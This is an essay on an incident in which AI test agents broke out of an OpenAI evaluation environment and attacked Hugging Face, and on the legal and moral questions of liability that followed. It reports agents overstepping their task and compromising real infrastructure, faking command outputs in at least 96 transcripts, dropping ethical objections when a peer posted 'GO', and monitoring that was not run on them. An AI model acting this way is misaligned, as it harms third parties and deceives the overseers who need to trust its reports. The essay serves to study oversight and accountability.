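Hugging Face thought the intruders were after the answers, and OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents had tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's version fits the agents' situation better, because they already had a way to produce their flags and many were confident that their task had no solution. But the two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want the record of a successful attempt either to copy the solution or to see what the scorer had accepted.

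METR worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which showed what each agent did and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. The investigators did not have time to check the tags in the table carefully.

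In at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent had faked the output of a command, although the fakes that METR found were small trials. The agents made little effort to disguise their chains of thought, which makes those a better guide to their motives. OpenAI set the period that METR could examine and could remove confidential details from what METR published. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US agency that investigates air crashes has.

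There is strong evidence that the agents wrote a lot about the scorer, but weaker evidence that this was why most of them attacked.

### A prediction, a cause or a reason

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* puts the word "motives" in quotation marks. The word is ambiguous even for people. Suppose an office worker buys a raffle ticket from a colleague. Her motive could mean the pattern that best predicts what she does, which may be that she buys whatever her colleagues are selling. It could also mean what caused this particular purchase, perhaps a fear of seeming mean, or the reason she would stand by if asked, perhaps that the money goes to a hospital.

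**A summary that predicts behaviour.** The motive METR attributes to the agents predicts their behaviour fairly well. An agent that only wanted the flag would have stopped on 8 July, whereas one that wanted to pass and had a false belief about the scorer would have carried on much as these agents did. The same motive explains very different activities, including faking records and setting traps that would send back information about the scorer. By Dennett's standard, this is good evidence that the agents had a goal.

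But a simpler prediction, that agents do what the others on the message board are doing, also fits the evidence without referring to the scorer. METR counted 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. Over 90% of them quickly joined in. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. To tell the two predictions apart, investigators would need cases where they differ, such as an agent that had learned the truth about the scorer while all the agents around it were still attacking.

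**A state that caused the attack.** OpenAI writes that reasoning about the scorer "caused the agents to continue" in many cases. Its evidence is mostly what the agents wrote. A model's account of itself can be wrong, as Haiku's account of its sum was. A chain of thought is better evidence than the PocketOS assistant's confession, because the model writes it before acting and can draw on it when it acts. But it could still leave out an important cause, such as a habit of joining in.

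Researchers could test this by running copies of the model in a sealed imitation of the test and truthfully telling half of them that the scorer checks only the flag. In each half, some copies would find a message board where others were attacking, and the rest would find a quiet one.

- If uncertainty about the scorer caused the attack, the copies that knew the truth would submit their flags and stop, even with a busy board.
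- If following others caused it, the copies with a quiet board would mostly stay out, whatever they believed about the scorer.

Researchers could also change the model's internal representation of the scorer, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit". METR could do neither, because OpenAI had shut down the research model and encrypted it. However, OpenAI reported an experiment in which adding the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The agents' circumstances therefore mattered a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show which motive they acted on.

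OpenAI's study of the model's training found that agents had sometimes been rewarded for cheating and for probing systems outside their task, and that such behaviour had become more common. This may explain how the agents came to have whatever state caused the attack. It still does not show whether that state was a habit of probing or a desire to pass, because the same training could have produced either.

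Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but METR found that such doubts rarely changed what they did. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. It seems to have lost track of its objection rather than answered it.

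Other agents acted on their objections. A few refused to take part. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for consent. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. These agents' reflections sometimes controlled what happened, unlike those of the side module in Alexander's robot.

To find out whether the agents endorsed their reasons, researchers could show an agent a record of its actions, with no test to pass and nobody urging it on. They could ask whether learning about the scorer was a good enough reason for the attack, then see whether its answer affected what it did next time. An agent that condemned the attack and then joined another would be like the imaginary robot that gives a thoughtful answer about its goals and goes back to shooting.

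The refusals are also relevant to whether the agents chose freely, because they show that agents built on these models could refuse, at least in McCarthy's sense that the system could identify refusing as an option and carry it out. But an incompatibilist would want to know whether an agent that joined could have refused given exactly the same messages and random numbers, which the refusals don't show.

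### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, models that it knew were dangerous.

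Bonta makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua, he says the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning it interfered with rights that a community shares. He wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

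OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, as reported by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. American courts have long been wary of the defence that everyone in an industry does the same. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court held the owners liable, since a whole industry can be too slow to take precautions. Pusateri's point could also help Bonta, because if every lab had identified the problem, OpenAI could have expected it.

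OpenAI's own account contains other evidence that it had some warning. One of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop. OpenAI had programs that monitor models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In its defence, OpenAI can say that the agents used flaws nobody knew about, and that the managers responsible had not understood what the message board meant. This defence is weaker because courts usually ask only whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen.

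A court could decide all this without deciding whether the agents had free will. If they had none, and their code and inputs fixed everything they did, OpenAI would have run a dangerous process with too little supervision. If each agent freely chose to attack, OpenAI would still have run them in an environment they could escape, after signs that earlier agents had done so. The case depends on what OpenAI knew, although what the agents knew and intended may help to show what the company should have expected.

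### Blaming the chatbot

One company, Air Canada, has already tried to avoid responsibility for what its AI system did. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give refunds for completed trips, and it refused to pay.

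In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure it was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

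The decision does not bind other courts, and a chatbot that misstates a refund policy is much simpler than 700 agents working together. But Rivers did not ask how sophisticated the chatbot was, whether it meant to mislead Moffatt or whether it could have answered differently, and his reasoning would have applied equally to a page of false text.

California has since passed a law against a similar defence. Assembly Bill 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies when someone sues a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed them. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain available, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The law therefore doesn't make developers liable for everything that their systems do. OpenAI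 could still argue that nobody could have expected the attack, but not that it is excused because the agents acted on their own. (The rule would apply more obviously if Hugging Face sued for its own losses than it does to a state suing on behalf of the public.)

Without a rule like this, free will might have entered the case through the law of causation. If a careless person creates a danger and someone else deliberately exploits it, a court may treat the second person's act as the real cause and excuse the first. A developer could argue that its agents likewise made a free decision. But even when the second person is human, American courts widely accept that a deliberate act doesn't excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it risked that very act. A hostel that gives strangers copies of its room keys can't escape liability by arguing that a thief freely chose to use one. Bonta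 similarly accuses OpenAI of failing to guard against what its agents might do.

### Risky agents without intentions

Criminal law is harder to apply. The security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is a crime only if someone does it knowingly. OpenAI may not have known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and the agents are not people whom a court can try. Chiappetta and Mahari call this sort of result an attribution failure. Developers may lack the mental state the law requires, users may be too far removed from the decision, and the system cannot bear legal duties, in which case no one is liable.

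Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many laws make liability depend on what someone intended or knew.
2. Current AI programs do not have intentions as people do.
3. If the law changed nothing, people could therefore avoid liability by using a program where they would otherwise have used a person.
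4. AI programs act on behalf of the people who design, deploy and use them.
5. So the law should judge what the programs do by objective standards, and hold those people to them.

An objective standard compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. The classic example is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837. Menlove built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him that it could catch fire, and he said he would chance it. When it burned the cottages down, his lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement and should not suffer for lacking the highest intelligence. The court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence. Some objective rules are stricter and hold defendants liable even if they took reasonable care. Under others, courts presume that people intend the foreseeable results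 of their actions.

Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation. An American politician who sues over a false statement has to show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This is hard to show when a chatbot invents a criminal record for a senator. Ayres and Balkin point out that the rule exists so that people won't be afraid to discuss public affairs, and a program cannot be afraid. They would treat the chatbot like a defective product and ask whether the companies behind it had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

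The second step of their argument is open to dispute. Haiku arguably intended to rhyme, and the Hugging Face agents made plans, assigned work and kept promises to each other over several days. But the proposal does not depend on this step, because a court could judge OpenAI by the care it took even if the agents did have intentions. It is harder to say what care is reasonable when nobody knows how to make such agents reliably safe. Menlove could have moved his haystack, but a developer may have to choose between running a test with imperfect safeguards and not running it. A court would then have to decide whether not running the test was the reasonable choice.

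Chiappetta and Mahari would still hold people liable, but would use the agents' apparent intentions to help set that standard. The higher a system scored on their test of foresight, persistence and similar qualities, the more supervision it would need, with human approval for its most consequential actions.

### The case for legal status

Some writers want the law to recognise AI systems themselves, as it already recognises companies. Burgess (2026) wrote *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* in response to recent reports of AI agents that had escaped their containment. He argues that a decision may not be traceable to any particular person, because several owners may supply the parts of one agent and its behaviour can change from one request to the next. The law could then extend responsibility to the agent. He imagines the law treating AI agents first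 as artefacts, later as minors and eventually as responsible individuals.

This argument fits the PocketOS case, which involved several companies' products, better than the Hugging Face case, in which one company trained the models, set the test and ran the agents. Burgess himself says that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it.

Another argument is that a machine with its own money or insurance could compensate its victims even when no human had been careless. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected that people could use such artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. If OpenAI had been able to make each of the 700 agents a separate legal person with $10, Hugging Face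 could have collected at most $7,000 from them. A legislature could require the agents to have more money or insurance, but it could also simply require the company to insure itself.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that legal rights could make AI systems less dangerous. A system that has its own goals but no rights has little to lose by fighting people. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it would have a reason to cooperate. The Hugging Face agents would have been difficult to influence this way. Some volunteered to ruin their own chances in the test to get information for the others, and one called the sacrifice "rational" because it had so little left to gain. The threat of a fine is unlikely to deter an agent that exists for a few days and gives up its prospects so readily. Salib and Goldstein could answer that the agents had nothing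 to lose partly because they had no legal rights, and that rights would matter more to systems that lasted longer.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, makes the more modest proposal that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. It also argues that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law. A court could then find that the agents had broken hacking law, while the company would still pay. For a case like Hugging Face, this seems more useful than full legal personality because it would give developers a clear standard to train towards. Some of the agents already met that standard when they declined to join.

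### Liability and blame

If Bonta wins, the court will have decided what OpenAI owes under California law, not who was morally to blame. An employer, for instance, may have to pay for a crash that a delivery driver caused, even if she chose and trained him carefully. OpenAI could also win for reasons unrelated to blame, for example if the court decides that public nuisance law does not cover this kind of risk.

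Some of the same evidence is relevant to both questions. The staff who handled the alert in June may deserve blame for letting the test continue, depending on what they understood and whether they had the authority to stop it. The people who decided not to monitor the agents' reasoning may also deserve blame. A penalty against the company would not distinguish between these people or show whether the reduced blame each deserves leaves a responsibility gap.

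Holding a company liable under Assembly Bill 316 wouldn't tell us whether its agents were to blame. The law stops a company from using its agents' autonomy as an excuse, whether the agents are guilty, innocent or incapable of being either. On LessWrong, a reader asked for the name of an agent that had refused to take part, so that people could honour it. If that agent deserved praise for refusing, then agents that raised the same objection and attacked anyway may deserve blame. But another agent's doubts disappeared as soon as it read the word "GO", so it seems too early to praise the agent that refused without knowing whether it would have refused again under pressure.
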